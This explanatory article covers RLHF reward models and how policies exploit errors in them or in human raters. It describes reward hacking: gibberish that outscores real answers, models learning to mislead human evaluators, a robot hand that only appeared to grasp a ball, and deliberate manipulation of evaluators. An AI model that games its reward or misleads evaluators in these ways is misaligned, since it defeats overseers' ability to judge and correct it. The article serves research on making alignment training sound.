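# Exploiting learned reward models versus persuading human raters

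## How human ratings become a training signal

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model to produce answers that people rate highly. Developers use it mainly on language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, after the models have learned to predict the next word in a large collection of text. No formula can determine whether a reply to a letter of complaint is good, so developers ask people to judge and then turn their judgements into a number that further training can raise. Lambert (2025) traces the method's roots to economics, philosophy and optimal control in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

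The person or model that scores an answer will sometimes be wrong, and training reinforces an answer that benefits from a mistake just as it reinforces a good one. A model built to predict people's ratings may give a high score to text that no person would like. Finding such text resembles the search for adversarial examples, which are inputs that make a neural network err. A person may approve a wrong answer because it is well argued or flattering, and winning that approval resembles persuasion. Telling the two apart requires knowing where in training people judge the answers and where a model does it for them.

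### From comparisons to a reward model

OpenAI described the classic version of the pipeline in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced the InstructGPT models. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors as annotators, people paid to write, compare or score answers. The annotators first wrote good answers to prompts, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers. This produced a starting policy. A policy is the model being trained, viewed as a rule that assigns a probability to each possible answer to a prompt, so sampling from it several times can produce different answers.

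For each of about 33,000 prompts, an annotator then ranked between four and nine such answers from best to worst. A ranking of four answers contains six pairs, and a ranking of nine contains 36, so the rankings gave OpenAI several hundred thousand judgments that one answer was better than another.

A reward model turns those statements into scores. It is a second neural network, usually a language model whose last layer the developers have replaced so that it returns a single number for a prompt and an answer. The link between numbers and comparisons is a statistical model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. If answer A has the score r_A and answer B the score r_B, the probability that a person prefers A is the logistic function of the difference:

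P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Suppose A scores 2.0 and B scores 1.0. For this difference of 1, the formula gives A a 73% chance of being preferred. A difference of 2 gives 88%, and equal scores give 50%. Training adjusts the reward model's parameters until the formula fits the annotators' choices. The loss for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability the formula gave to the annotator's choice. In the example, the loss is 0.31 if the annotator preferred A and 1.31 if they preferred B. In the second case, training pushes the two scores towards each other.

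The formula uses only the differences between scores. Adding 100 to every score changes nothing, so the scale has no natural zero, and OpenAI had to set one by shifting the scores until the annotators' own written answers averaged zero. The formula also assumes that one number per answer is enough. If people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of scores can reproduce their choices. *Lecture 8*, which accompanies Lambert's textbook *The RLHF Book*, states that real preferences drift while annotators work, depend on framing, can be circular, and have several dimensions that the method reduces to one.

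Annotators also disagree with one another. Those who produced the InstructGPT training data agreed on about 73% of comparisons. On comparisons left out of its training data, the reward model picked the annotator's choice about 70 to 72% of the time. It therefore predicted an annotator's choice about as well as another annotator would have on answers like those in its training data, but it may be less accurate on other kinds of answers.

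### Training the policy against the score

Once the reward model is trained, it can score answers without human annotators. The policy answers a prompt, the reward model scores the answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters to make high-scoring answers more probable and low-scoring ones less probable. The process then repeats with another prompt. For InstructGPT, OpenAI used an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) and trained on 256,000 answers to about 31,000 prompts, none of which had human labels. The reward model was a frozen evaluator, meaning that it did not change during this training. Developers can collect new comparisons of the improved policy's answers and train a new reward model, but most of the InstructGPT comparisons concerned answers from the earlier, imitation-trained policies.

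Developers use software to score most answers mainly because human ratings are expensive. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave human evaluators up to three minutes to judge an answer about a long passage, and paid them $3 for a correct judgement and $1.50 for a wrong one. At those rates, judging 256,000 answers would cost between $384,000 and $768,000 and could take 12,800 hours. That is a modest number of answers by later standards, and Lambert's *Lecture 10* shows a run on OLMo 2, an openly documented model, with about a million scored answers. A developer who trains many candidate versions before each release soon needs several million scores, and software produces nearly all of them.

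The policy receives only a score from each of these judgements. An annotator may have preferred an answer because it was correct, or because it was long and sounded confident, but the score does not record the reason. If the reward model has learned to score longer answers higher, training makes them more probable, just as it would if the annotators wanted longer answers. Nothing in the training loop distinguishes a score that an answer earned on its merits from one caused by an error in the reward model.

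A developer can also use a reward model without changing the policy's parameters. In best-of-n sampling, the policy produces n answers to the same prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user receives only the highest-scoring one. Because this procedure is simple, researchers often use it to study how much one can optimize against a reward model. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used values of n up to 60,000 in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*.

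Both methods move the distribution of answers away from the starting policy, and the usual measure of how far is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For each possible answer y, take the logarithm of the ratio between its probability under the new policy π and its probability under the starting policy π_ref, then average over answers from the new policy:

KL = Σ π(y) · log( π(y) / π_ref(y) )

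Identical policies have a KL divergence of zero. If the starting policy splits evenly between a prompt's only two possible answers and training shifts the split to 90–10, the divergence is 0.37 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). Gao and colleagues calculate the divergence for best-of-n as log n − (n − 1)/n. This is 1.8 nats for n = 16, about 6 for n = 1,000 and about 10 for n = 60,000, so adding one nat requires almost three times as many samples.

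Developers have reason to keep the divergence small because the reward model learned from answers that resemble the starting policy's, and its scores become less trustworthy as the policy's answers become less like them. Overoptimization means continuing to train after higher scores stop meaning better answers. Lambert lists some of the more obvious symptoms, including repeated text, sudden switches of language and mathematical reasoning that is easy to follow but badly wrong.

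The standard precaution is a KL penalty. Instead of the bare score r(y), the policy trains on

r(y) − β · log( π(y) / π_ref(y) )

where β sets the strength of the penalty. An answer that has become much more probable than it was at the start must now earn a higher score to justify the change. The mathematics gives the exact policy that this objective favours: take the starting policy, multiply the probability of each answer by exp(r(y)/β), and rescale so that the probabilities add up to one. A large β leaves the starting policy almost untouched, and a small one concentrates the probability on the highest-scoring answers.

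InstructGPT used a weak KL penalty, with β = 0.02. At that value, an answer that has become 22,000 times as probable as it was before reinforcement learning loses only 0.2 reward points, a gap at which people would prefer the higher-scoring of two answers 55% of the time. In the optimal policy, a lead of 0.1 points multiplies one answer's odds against another by almost 150. PPO stops well short of that optimum in practice, so the number of training steps also limits how far the policy moves. Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping training early, though they warn that the result may depend on their settings.

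KL divergence is a poor measure for comparing methods, because reinforcement learning uses far more of it than best-of-n does for a similar gain in score. Within one method, it works well as a budget. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) relates that budget to the amount of human data, using a large reward model in place of human judges. Quality rose roughly with the square root of whichever was smaller, the KL budget or the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Past a certain point, then, further optimization gains nothing unless the developer also collects many more comparisons, because quality depends only on their logarithm.

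### What can supply the score

The loop does not depend on a reward model. Any procedure that returns a number for an answer will do.

One alternative is a language-model judge, which developers prompt to grade answers, often after it has written out its reasoning. The judge follows written instructions, so it doesn't need to be trained on comparisons for the task. *O-Researcher* (2026) used such a judge to train a system that writes research reports. The judge graded each report on comprehensiveness, insight, readability and how well it followed instructions. This grade made up 60% of the training score, and the rest rewarded the system's use of its search tools and correct formatting.

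For some tasks an automatic check is enough. A program can compare the final line of a mathematical solution with the known answer, or run code against unit tests, which check that it gives the right output for a given input. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek used such checks to train the first version of its R1 reasoning model, and left out learned reward models so that the policy could not exploit them. For the full R1 model, DeepSeek brought back preference-based rewards in the last stage, when training widened from reasoning problems to tasks of every kind. Lambert considers automatic checks much less prone to overoptimization, and developers who rely on them often drop the KL penalty. The recipes for the Chinese models GLM-5 and Kimi K3 omit it, although most RLHF proper still used one in 2026.

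People can supply scores as well. A rater is anyone whose judgement of an answer the developer collects. Some raters are annotators, who are paid to follow written instructions. Others are users, who have their own problem to solve and react to the answer they get, either with a thumbs up or down or less directly, by asking for another answer, closing the tab or replying angrily. OpenAI used thumbs ratings as one of several reward signals in training GPT-4o in April 2025, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). But users only rate answers they have already read, so even with this feedback, a model that predicts which answers get a thumbs up has to score the new answers that the policy produces in training.

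Raters have a more direct influence later, before a release, when OpenAI shows a candidate model to a small share of users. It looks at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices in side-by-side comparisons and how much they use the model. OpenAI uses these reactions to help make a single decision, whether to release the finished model, whereas the training loop scores hundreds of thousands of answers.

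### Three scores for one answer

The evaluator in the training loop is seldom the person whose opinion the developer wants, and that person may also be wrong, so it helps to distinguish three scores, which Wen and colleagues define as functions of the same prompt and answer. True quality, R*, is what the developer wants, such as whether a program works. The human rating, R_human, is the score that a rater would give, typically one person with limited time. The training reward, R_train, is the only score that training uses, and is normally a cheap automatic substitute for the human rating.

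In their programming task, the policy writes a program to solve an algorithmic problem. R* is 1 if the program passes every unit test in the benchmark, 34 on average, and 0 otherwise. R_human is the verdict of a student with programming experience, who has ten minutes to decide whether the program is correct and may write tests and run it. In a pilot study, the students wrote an average of 2.4 tests per program, all with simple inputs. Wen and colleagues designed R_train to match this, so it is 1 if the program passes the two simplest tests in the benchmark. R_train had a correlation of 0.59 with the students' verdicts, which was almost as high as the correlation between one student and another (0.63) and higher than that between R* and the students' verdicts (0.49).

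A program that handles short lists but fails on long ones passes the two simplest tests, so R_train is 1. A student who tries only short lists will approve it, so R_human is also 1, but R* is 0. The program is rewarded because of rater error, the gap between the human rating and true quality. An answer padded with rare word fragments that happen to raise a reward model's score, a quirk Lambert mentions, has a high R_train, but any reader would reject it at a glance. It is rewarded because of model error, the gap between the training reward and the human rating.

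## Two errors an optimized answer can exploit

A bad answer can earn a high training reward through model error, through rater error or through both. One equation separates them:

R_train − R* = (R_train − R_human) + (R_human − R*)

The left side is the amount by which the training reward overstates true quality. The first bracket is model error and the second is rater error. R_human cancels out, so the equation holds whatever its value, but its definition determines how the overstatement is divided between the two errors. R_human therefore has to mean the rating of particular people under particular conditions, such as the average score from annotators who have three minutes and cannot consult the source. Suppose these annotators give 8 to an answer with an invented quotation, the reward model also gives it 8, and it deserves 2. The six excess points are rater error. If the developer instead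 defines R_human as the rating of people who can look up the quotation and therefore give the answer 2, the same six points are model error.

Either error can be negative, and the two can cancel. If an answer deserves 8, but annotators rate it 4 and the reward model gives it 8, then the annotators' error is −4, the reward model's error relative to the annotators is +4, and the training reward is correct. Retraining the reward model to match the annotators more closely would then make the reward less accurate.

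### Putting the scores on one scale

Subtracting one score from another makes sense only if both have the same zero and unit, and reward scores have no fixed zero or unit. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) point out in *Helping or Herding?* that, because annotators normally compare answers to the same prompt, a reward model can add a different constant to its scores for each prompt and fit the comparisons equally well. The review *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026) relates this problem to how the comparisons connect answers. If no chain of comparisons links two answers, the data do not determine the difference between their scores.

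The size of one point in a fitted score depends on how carefully raters compared the answers. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) models raters with limited attention and shows that, if they have no other bias and attend equally to every comparison, the fitted scores equal true quality multiplied by the level of attention. Hurried raters miss differences, so their choices look more random and the scores are closer together. One point from a hurried panel may reflect the same difference in quality as two points from a careful one.

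Gao and colleagues set the zero at the starting policy's average score, which makes reward models comparable with one another but not with human raters. To compare a reward model with human raters, a developer can ask annotators to rate a sample of answers from 0 to 10, fit a curve that converts reward scores into average ratings, and have experts judge true quality on the same scale without a time limit. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, require that this sample not overlap with the answers used in training, search or final evaluation. They also warn against converting scores to ranks, because ranks don't show how far apart two scores are. Where no common scale is defensible, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026), in *EvalSafetyGap*, suggest alternatives such as reporting how far the rankings disagree. Wen and colleagues' programming task avoids this problem because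 all three of its scores are either 0 or 1.

A reward model that fits human ratings of ordinary answers may be wrong about strange ones. If the model is linear, for example, it can score a strange answer at 12 when the highest rating a person can give is 10.

### Four answers to one question

Suppose a user asks a question about a long document and the policy produces four answers, with these invented scores:

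| Answer | Training reward | Human rating | True quality | Model error | Rater error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain and correct | 6 | 6 | 8 | 0 | −2 |
| Confident and wrong, with an invented quotation | 8 | 8 | 2 | 0 | +6 |
| Padded | 8.5 | 6 | 5 | +2.5 | +1 |
| Gibberish | 12 | 0 | 0 | +12 | 0 |

The reward model scores the gibberish highest, entirely because of model error. Human raters choose the confident wrong answer because of rater error. The plain answer is the best of the four, but the reward model scores it lowest.

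Developers soon notice gibberish, but if they filter it out, the padded answer ranks first. Raters score the padded and plain answers equally, so the padded answer's 2.5-point lead over the plain one in the reward model's scores is model error. The raters also made an error, because they should have scored the plain answer three points higher. If developers then stop the reward model from overrating padding, the confident wrong answer ranks first. Raters rank it first too, so even a reward model that reproduced every human rating would do the same. Removing model error therefore leads the policy to the answer people like best, which here is the second worst of the four.

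An evaluator that is right on average can also overrate the answer it selects, because the highest score tends to go to an answer with a large positive error. For best-of-n sampling, Afrin and Shihab show that if errors follow a normal distribution around zero with standard deviation s, the selected answer's score is too high by at most s·√(2 log n) on average. With s equal to one point, the limit is 2.4 points for n = 16 and 3.7 points for n = 1,000. It applies to the total error, so sampling more answers can increase both the rater error in the training reward and the model error for the selected answer.

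Experiments that replace people with a large reward model measure only model error. In Gao and colleagues' study, a reward model with six billion parameters stood in for the human judges, and the answer it scored higher always counted as the better one. R_human therefore equaled R*, and rater error was zero by construction. They call this the main limitation of their work, since overoptimization can also come from a mismatch between people's labels and what those people want. They cite a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball when it wasn't. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* has the same limitation.

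### Tests that separate the errors

In practice the developer sees a high training reward and does not know the other two scores. Two tests with people narrow down the explanation:

| Fresh raters, original conditions | Raters with more time or tools | Likely explanation for the high training reward |
|---|---|---|
| Low rating | Low rating | Model error |
| High rating | Low rating | Rater error |
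| High rating | High rating | A good answer, or a flaw that the extra help does not expose |
| Low rating | High rating | A good answer that ordinary raters underrate |

Fresh raters are people whose judgements did not train the reward model. They should work under the same conditions as the original annotators and should not know which policy wrote the answer. If the developer uses experts with much more time, a low rating could come from either error. A single person's rating is also weak evidence, because annotators often disagree.

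Collecting more verdicts under the same conditions does not solve every problem. In Xing's model, the log-odds that raters choose answer A over answer B are

log-odds = pull + attention × (quality of A − quality of B)

where the pull is anything that sways raters regardless of quality, such as the order of the answers or a confident tone. An even split can mean that the answers are equally good, which Xing calls "hard because close", or that raters missed a large difference, which is "hard because hidden". Xing proves that comparisons alone cannot distinguish these cases. Whatever qualities and levels of attention one assumes, some set of pulls reproduces the votes exactly.

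More time or better tools can break the tie because they change raters' attention. Suppose the plain answer is A and the confident wrong one is B, the difference in quality is 6, and the invented quotation has a pull of −2. With attention at 0.1, the log-odds are −1.4 and 20% of raters choose the plain answer. With attention at 0.5, the log-odds rise to +1 and 73% choose it. If the answers were equally good, the extra attention would not change the split. When one is better, more attention moves votes towards it, provided the pull stays constant.

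But more time does not always mean closer attention. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), annotators checked annotations that an AI system had suggested, and the time they spent barely correlated with their accuracy. Those who took longer also "corrected" more suggestions that were already right. The annotators chose their own pace, so the less certain ones may have been slower. A developer can avoid that ambiguity by assigning time limits at random, and should include answers already known to be good, in case raters who look harder give every answer a lower score. Giving raters tools also carries a risk, because an AI assistant changes the pull as well as the attention if raters defer to it.

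A cheaper test is to score the answer with a second, independently trained reward model. A much lower score suggests that the first model made an error of its own, although the second could be wrong instead. Making the models independent is difficult. Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained five copies of the language model T5 that differed only in their random seeds, then trained five reward models from each copy. All 25 were about equally accurate on ordinary comparisons, but two from different pretraining runs disagreed more than half the time about which of 16 answers was best. Reward models from the same pretraining run overrated each other's top-scoring answers, so a second model whose seed differs only in the final stage of training is a poor check.

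Shared preference data also hides errors. Eisenstein and colleagues evaluated the policy's answers with a larger T5 reward model trained on the same comparisons and with PaLM 2, a language model that was not trained on them. PaLM 2's ratings showed quality falling in more cases than the T5 model's scores did as the policy moved away from its starting point.

When both reward models give an answer a high score, the answer may be good, it may exploit rater error, or it may exploit an error shared by both models. Eisenstein and colleagues found an example of a shared model error. After they trained a chatbot against the average of five reward models, about half its answers contained lists. In the human data, lists appeared in about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers, so the annotators had shown no preference for them.

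Adding more judges does not help detect an error they all share. If every judge overrates an answer by three points, the scores are the same as if the answer were three points better and every judge were right. Afrin and Shihab prove that, in general, no one can detect a shared error from scores alone, so a developer needs an outside measure of quality. In one of their tests, averaging four judges reduced error only as much as averaging 1.5 independent ones would have.

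The outside measure has its own errors. If an expert panel underrates an answer, every judge appears to overrate it. Afrin and Shihab show that two outside measures with unrelated errors would solve this, ideally an exact check and a separate judge. The two learned judges they compared in this role had a rank correlation of 0.42 on school mathematics and −0.21 on open-ended prompts. The method is therefore least dependable on open-ended tasks, where no exact check exists.

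### Whether misleading people is harder and more harmful

Wen and colleagues argue that exploiting the training reward is less harmful than exploiting human ratings, because people who recognize a bad output can reject it. They also argue that it is easier, because the training rewards in earlier work were usually simple and the policy observes the training reward directly but not the human rating.

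The claim about harm nearly follows from the definition of model error, since a rater who sees the gibberish gives it 0. But someone has to look before the answer takes effect, and an AI agent may write and run a script that nobody reads. The flaw must also be visible in a single answer. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained a model to write factually accurate summaries, the summaries became shorter and lost many of their numbers. A reader without the source document would not know that a figure was missing. Inspection still works better against model error than against rater error, because the invented quotation may fool developers who spot-check answers just as it fools raters. Rater error is therefore harder to catch, but not always more damaging, since a small mistake that everyone overlooks may matter less than an unread script that deletes files.

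The two kinds of evaluator differ less clearly in simplicity. Wen and colleagues give the example of ROUGE, which counts the words a summary shares with a reference text and can give a high score to a barely readable summary. A large reward model is far more complex than ROUGE, and hurried people may also follow simple rules, like the students who tried only a few easy inputs on each program.

The point about observation is stronger, because the policy receives no human ratings in training. A trick that works on people therefore has to carry over from the reward model, and the larger the reward model's error, the harder that is. If the reward model reproduced human ratings exactly, every training reward would equal a human rating and nothing would have to carry over. As reward models improve, errors that only they make become harder to find, while rater error stays as easy to find as before.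 Wen and colleagues' argument therefore applies better to crude training rewards than to accurate ones.

### Persuasion without contact

An answer can sway people even if the policy that wrote it has never met them and has no intention of changing their minds. If the features that raise the score also win people over, they will approve answers they should reject. The policy may not be persuading anyone in the sense of intending to change a particular person's mind, because nothing in the training loop requires it to have any notion of a rater.

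Research on vision has tested whether an input optimized only against models can mislead people. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) altered photographs so that ten image classifiers would mistake, say, a cat for a dog. They used no human responses in the optimization, although they gave each classifier an extra layer that blurred images roughly as the eye does. They showed the pictures to 38 people for about 0.06 to 0.07 seconds each. In some trials neither available answer was correct, such as when people had to call an airplane a cat or a dog. These trials tested whether the alterations steered people towards a particular wrong answer or just made the pictures harder to see. The alterations did influence people's choices. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*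 (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) later reported further evidence of this effect.

People do not always share a network's errors. The 2020 study *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* found only weak and variable agreement between people and networks on images that fool networks. Agreement fell to near chance once the researchers controlled for details such as the selection of images and the answer options. Elsayed and colleagues had made shared errors more likely by designing images to fool ten classifiers at once and showing them to people very briefly.

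A policy can exploit human weaknesses more directly through a reward model. Unlike an image classifier, whose training labels are mostly correct, a reward model learns from judgements that include raters' mistakes, and reproducing those mistakes lowers its training loss. In Wen and colleagues' study, no raters judged the policies' answers during training, yet people afterwards approved more of the wrong ones. The effect was much smaller when the researchers trained on correctness itself, which suggests that the flawed training reward caused it.

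Adversarial search and persuasion can produce the same answer. Elsayed and colleagues define an adversarial example as an input designed to cause a mistake, whether or not people make the same mistake. An answer that misleads both the reward model and the rater fits that definition and is also persuasive.

### Human evaluators and frozen evaluators

The standard pipeline freezes the reward model, while people can learn. But developers can also retrain a reward model on fresh comparisons as the policy changes, so the ability to adapt is not unique to human raters. Gao and colleagues estimate the benefit of retraining for a policy that moves a distance d from its starting point, where d is the square root of the KL divergence. Dividing that distance into k equal stages, with a new reward model for each, would raise final quality by an amount proportional to d·log k, so going from two stages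 to four helps as much as going from one to two. The estimate assumes that each stage behaves like the first and, like the rest of the study, that raters make no errors.

New comparisons from real annotators would correct only some of the scores in the four-answer example. The annotators would reject the gibberish and rate the padded answer no higher than the plain one, and the updated reward model would learn to do the same. But the annotators would again prefer the answer with the invented quotation, so its training reward would stay at 8.

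Human raters can also be fixed targets in practice. Annotators who never find out which of their judgements were wrong have little reason to change them. If each annotator sees only a few answers from any one policy, nobody gains much experience of how its answers mislead. By contrast, someone who uses a chatbot every day may eventually discover that it invents quotations and begin to check them. Hurried annotators who get no feedback on their mistakes are both the human audience that research on persuasion assumes and the kind of fixed target on which adversarial search works best.

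## Searching for errors in a fixed reward model

A frozen reward model gives an answer the same score every time, so an error that inflates the score once will keep inflating it throughout training. Training for a higher score is therefore in effect a search for such errors, even though no part of the training loop is designed for that.

The formula for the optimal policy under a KL penalty of strength β shows how large the effect can be. It multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(r/β). Since the training reward r is the human rating plus model error, the multiplier is a product:

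exp(r/β) = exp(human rating/β) × exp(model error/β)

A point of model error therefore counts as much as a point of human approval. If people like two answers equally but the reward model overrates one of them by two points, then with β = 0.5 the error makes that answer's probability grow e⁴, or about 55, times as much as the other's. With β = 0.25, the factor is almost 3,000. In *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) derive the resulting loss of quality exactly and show that it depends on this exponential of the error, so weakening the penalty magnifies the largest errors most.

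The comparisons that train a reward model do little to limit those errors. If every annotator prefers one answer to another, a model that scores it 5 points higher predicts that choice with a probability of 99.3%, and a difference of 50 points fits the data slightly better. Monteiro Paes and colleagues argue that a reward model's errors can grow without limit even if it fits its comparisons perfectly, because a comparison records which answer a person preferred but not by how much.

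### How quality rises and then falls

Gao and colleagues measured how this search affects answer quality. They used a six-billion-parameter reward model in place of human judges to label 100,000 pairs of answers. They then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these comparisons. Finally, they optimized a policy against each small model and tracked the score the large model gave the policy's answers, which they call the gold score.

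The small models' scores kept rising as optimization went on. The gold score rose at first and then fell. Two formulas describe its path, where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy:

Reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b·log d)

Best-of-n: R = d(a − b·d)

R is the gain in gold score since the start, in standard deviations. The coefficient a sets how fast quality improves early on, and b sets how quickly that improvement fades and reverses; each method has its own values for both. Gao and colleagues found the formulas by trying different curves. They chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results at n = 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula cannot be right very close to the start, where it implies an infinitely steep rise.

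Suppose a = 1 and b = 0.4 for a reinforcement learning run. The gold score peaks where its slope, a − b − b·log d, is zero. This happens at log d = 1.5, so d = 4.48 and the KL divergence is about 20. The gain at the peak is 1.79. If training continues to twice that distance, the gain falls to 1.10, and at d = 12.2 the policy is no better than it was before training. A developer who watched only the training reward would see its highest value so far at that point.

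Best-of-n peaks at d = a/(2b). With a = 1 and b = 0.2, for example, the peak is at d = 2.5, or about 1,400 samples. Drawing more than that makes the selected answer worse on average.

With larger reward models, optimization could go further before the gain peaked. In the reinforcement learning runs, b fell smoothly as the reward model grew, while a stayed almost constant. Small changes in b have a large effect. In the example above, reducing it from 0.4 to 0.3 moves the peak to d = 10.3 and raises the gain there to 3.09. Training on more comparisons also helped, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 were hardly better than chance.

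Policy size made surprisingly little difference to how much the policy exploited the reward model. A policy with six billion parameters started out better than one with 1.2 billion and gained less from training, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between its training reward and its gold score was almost the same. However, Gao and colleagues compared only these two sizes, both from the GPT-3 family, which is far less capable than current models.

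### Noise and unfamiliar answers

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In 2018 Manheim and Garrabrant distinguished four ways this can happen, and Gao and colleagues use these categories to interpret the rise and fall of the gold score.

Regressional Goodhart comes from noise. As in best-of-n sampling, choosing high scores selects partly for good answers and partly for lucky errors. If quality and error are independent and both follow normal distributions, then on average

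gain in quality = gain in score × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error))

If quality has a variance of 1 and the error has a variance of 0.5, a three-point gain in score brings a two-point gain in quality. Quality rises more slowly than the score but never falls, so this kind of noise cannot explain why the gold score began to fall.

Gao and colleagues attribute most of the downturn to extremal Goodhart, in which optimization produces answers unlike any in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in the comparisons, the reward model would learn to score length highly. The policy would then write answers longer than any the annotators saw, and at some point the extra length would stop helping or do harm. The coefficient b mostly reflects this effect, so its decline in larger reward models suggests that they score unfamiliar answers more accurately.

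Length can also mislead without being extreme. Informative answers may tend to be long, but padding an answer does not make it informative. This is causal Goodhart, which in these experiments would look much like noise. In the fourth type, adversarial Goodhart, the policy deliberately manipulates its evaluator. Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to do this, and warn that their formulas may not hold for models that can.

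A KL penalty does not always protect against extreme errors. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) show in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that its protection depends on how often such errors occur. For example, a reward model might overrate a worthless answer by 1,000 points, and the starting policy might give that answer once in a billion tries. Raising the answer's probability to 1% adds 10 points to the average reward but only 0.15 nats to the KL divergence, because the policy behaves as before 99% of the time. If errors have a heavy tail, meaning that extreme values are not too rare, a policy can always gain more reward for the same KL divergence by favoring answers with larger errors. Its reward can rise without limit while its answers remain no better than at the start.

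Kwa and colleagues searched existing reward models for extreme scores and found distributions consistent with light tails, which prevent a policy from gaining arbitrarily high reward while barely diverging from the original model. Quality can still fall under an ordinary reward model, as the gold scores show, but probably not because of heavy tails. They warn that future sources of reward may have heavier tails.

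### What more comparisons can buy

Retraining the reward model on the current policy's answers makes those answers familiar. Gao and colleagues' estimate of the benefit follows from their formula for reinforcement learning. If each of k stages covers a distance of d/k and gains (d/k)(a − b·log(d/k)), the total gain is

R = d(a − b·log d + b·log k)

With a = 1, b = 0.4 and d = 4.48, one stage gives 1.79, two give 3.04 and four give 4.28. The extra term contains b but not a, so retraining reduces the damage from unfamiliar answers but does not change the effect of noise. Taken literally, the formula also implies that every stage could run to its own peak and gain another 1.79, without limit, but Gao and colleagues did not expect it to hold for arbitrarily many stages.

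Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tried four rounds of retraining. In each round, a reward model with seven billion parameters labelled new answers to 1,000 prompts in place of human raters. The policy had 410 million parameters, and the reward models it trained against had 70 million or 160 million. Overoptimization shrank from round to round, but for most methods the gains diminished after the third, and some overoptimization remained after the fourth. This result counts against the idea that every round can add as much as the last, and is broadly compatible with a benefit that grows with log k, although the experiment did not test that formula directly.

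When retraining, Wolf and colleagues got much better results by training each reward model on the comparisons from every round so far than by using only the latest ones. Restarting from the original policy in each round was also reliable, whereas a policy carried over from the previous round often failed to recover from early overoptimization, even though the reward model had improved. A reward model again supplied the labels in place of people, so these experiments cannot show whether fresh labels would correct rater error.

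*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* explains why more data brings such slowly growing benefits. In its theoretical model, the quality of each possible answer is an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers and provide no information about the rest. The most a policy can do with the data is therefore to choose the best answer among those 2M, and the best of many normal draws improves only with the square root of the logarithm of their number. Adding the limit from the divergence budget K gives

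gain ≤ σ·√(2·min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

where p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. A developer should therefore set the divergence budget close to log(pM). A smaller budget wastes data, while a larger one lets the policy move further than the data can guide it. Even if every answer were relevant to every prompt, 300,000 comparisons would support a budget of only about 13 nats.

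In the experiments, a reward model with 70 billion parameters labelled between 600 and 300,000 comparisons for training smaller reward models, with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. If the gain is proportional to √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons, that 500-fold increase in data raises the gain by just 40%. For the smallest reward model, a curve based on √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in peak quality, compared with 80% for a curve based on √M and 57% for a straight line. A curve based on log M did almost as well, at 99.0%, and slightly better than √(log M) when a third of the labels were wrong. The evidence for slow growth is therefore stronger than the evidence for the exact formula √(log M). The experiments also only selected or reweighted answers that a fixed policy had already written, without training a policy.

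### Gibberish that outscores good answers

A reward model can be badly wrong outside its training data even if it predicts human preferences very well within it. Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, tested a reward model that ranked first on RewardBench 2, a public benchmark. It gave an average of 17.5 points to answers by OpenAI's GPT-5 and 43.8 to optimized gibberish, strings of repeated fragments from several languages and bits of computer code. All 800 gibberish responses outscored the GPT-5 answer to the same prompt. A second reward model, built on a different language model, also scored optimized gibberish higher in more than 90% of cases.

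When Zhang and colleagues gave the top-ranked reward model random strings, it scored them at −3.4 on average and never above the GPT-5 answer, so it did not simply favour strange text. High-scoring gibberish must therefore be very rare among all possible strings, which is why an optimizer could find it but a benchmark of ordinary answers would not.

Zhang and colleagues deliberately searched without the constraints that keep ordinary training close to normal language. Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) came closer to ordinary training in *Reward Under Attack*. They studied process reward models, which score each step of a solution, and trained a small language model on competition mathematics problems with those scores as its only reward. The language model's scores rose above 0.9 out of 1, but it solved fewer than 4% of the problems. The researchers attribute about 43% of the rise in score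 to changes in style.

The low accuracy is unsurprising, since the problems were very hard for a model with 1.5 billion parameters. The more important result is that the reward models gave nearly perfect scores to solutions that were almost all wrong. Their errors also led the policy to produce different kinds of answers. One reward model favored elaborate but faulty reasoning, while another favored answers too short for it to find an error.

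### How far the comparison with adversarial examples holds

Adversarial examples for image classifiers also come from optimization. Random noise usually leaves a classifier's output unchanged, but an optimized alteration of the same size can change it. The low scores that reward models give random strings fit the same pattern. A developer who tests a reward model only on random or unusual text may therefore conclude that it is robust when it is not.

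Adversarial images often fool classifiers other than the one they target, but the evidence on whether errors transfer between reward models is mixed. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) trained policies to attack three leading reward models and found different weaknesses in each. One gave high scores to answers that merely repeated the prompt, another to long texts with nonsense in the middle, and the third to answers without punctuation. The attacks transferred weakly in one case and not at all between the two models from the same developer, NVIDIA.

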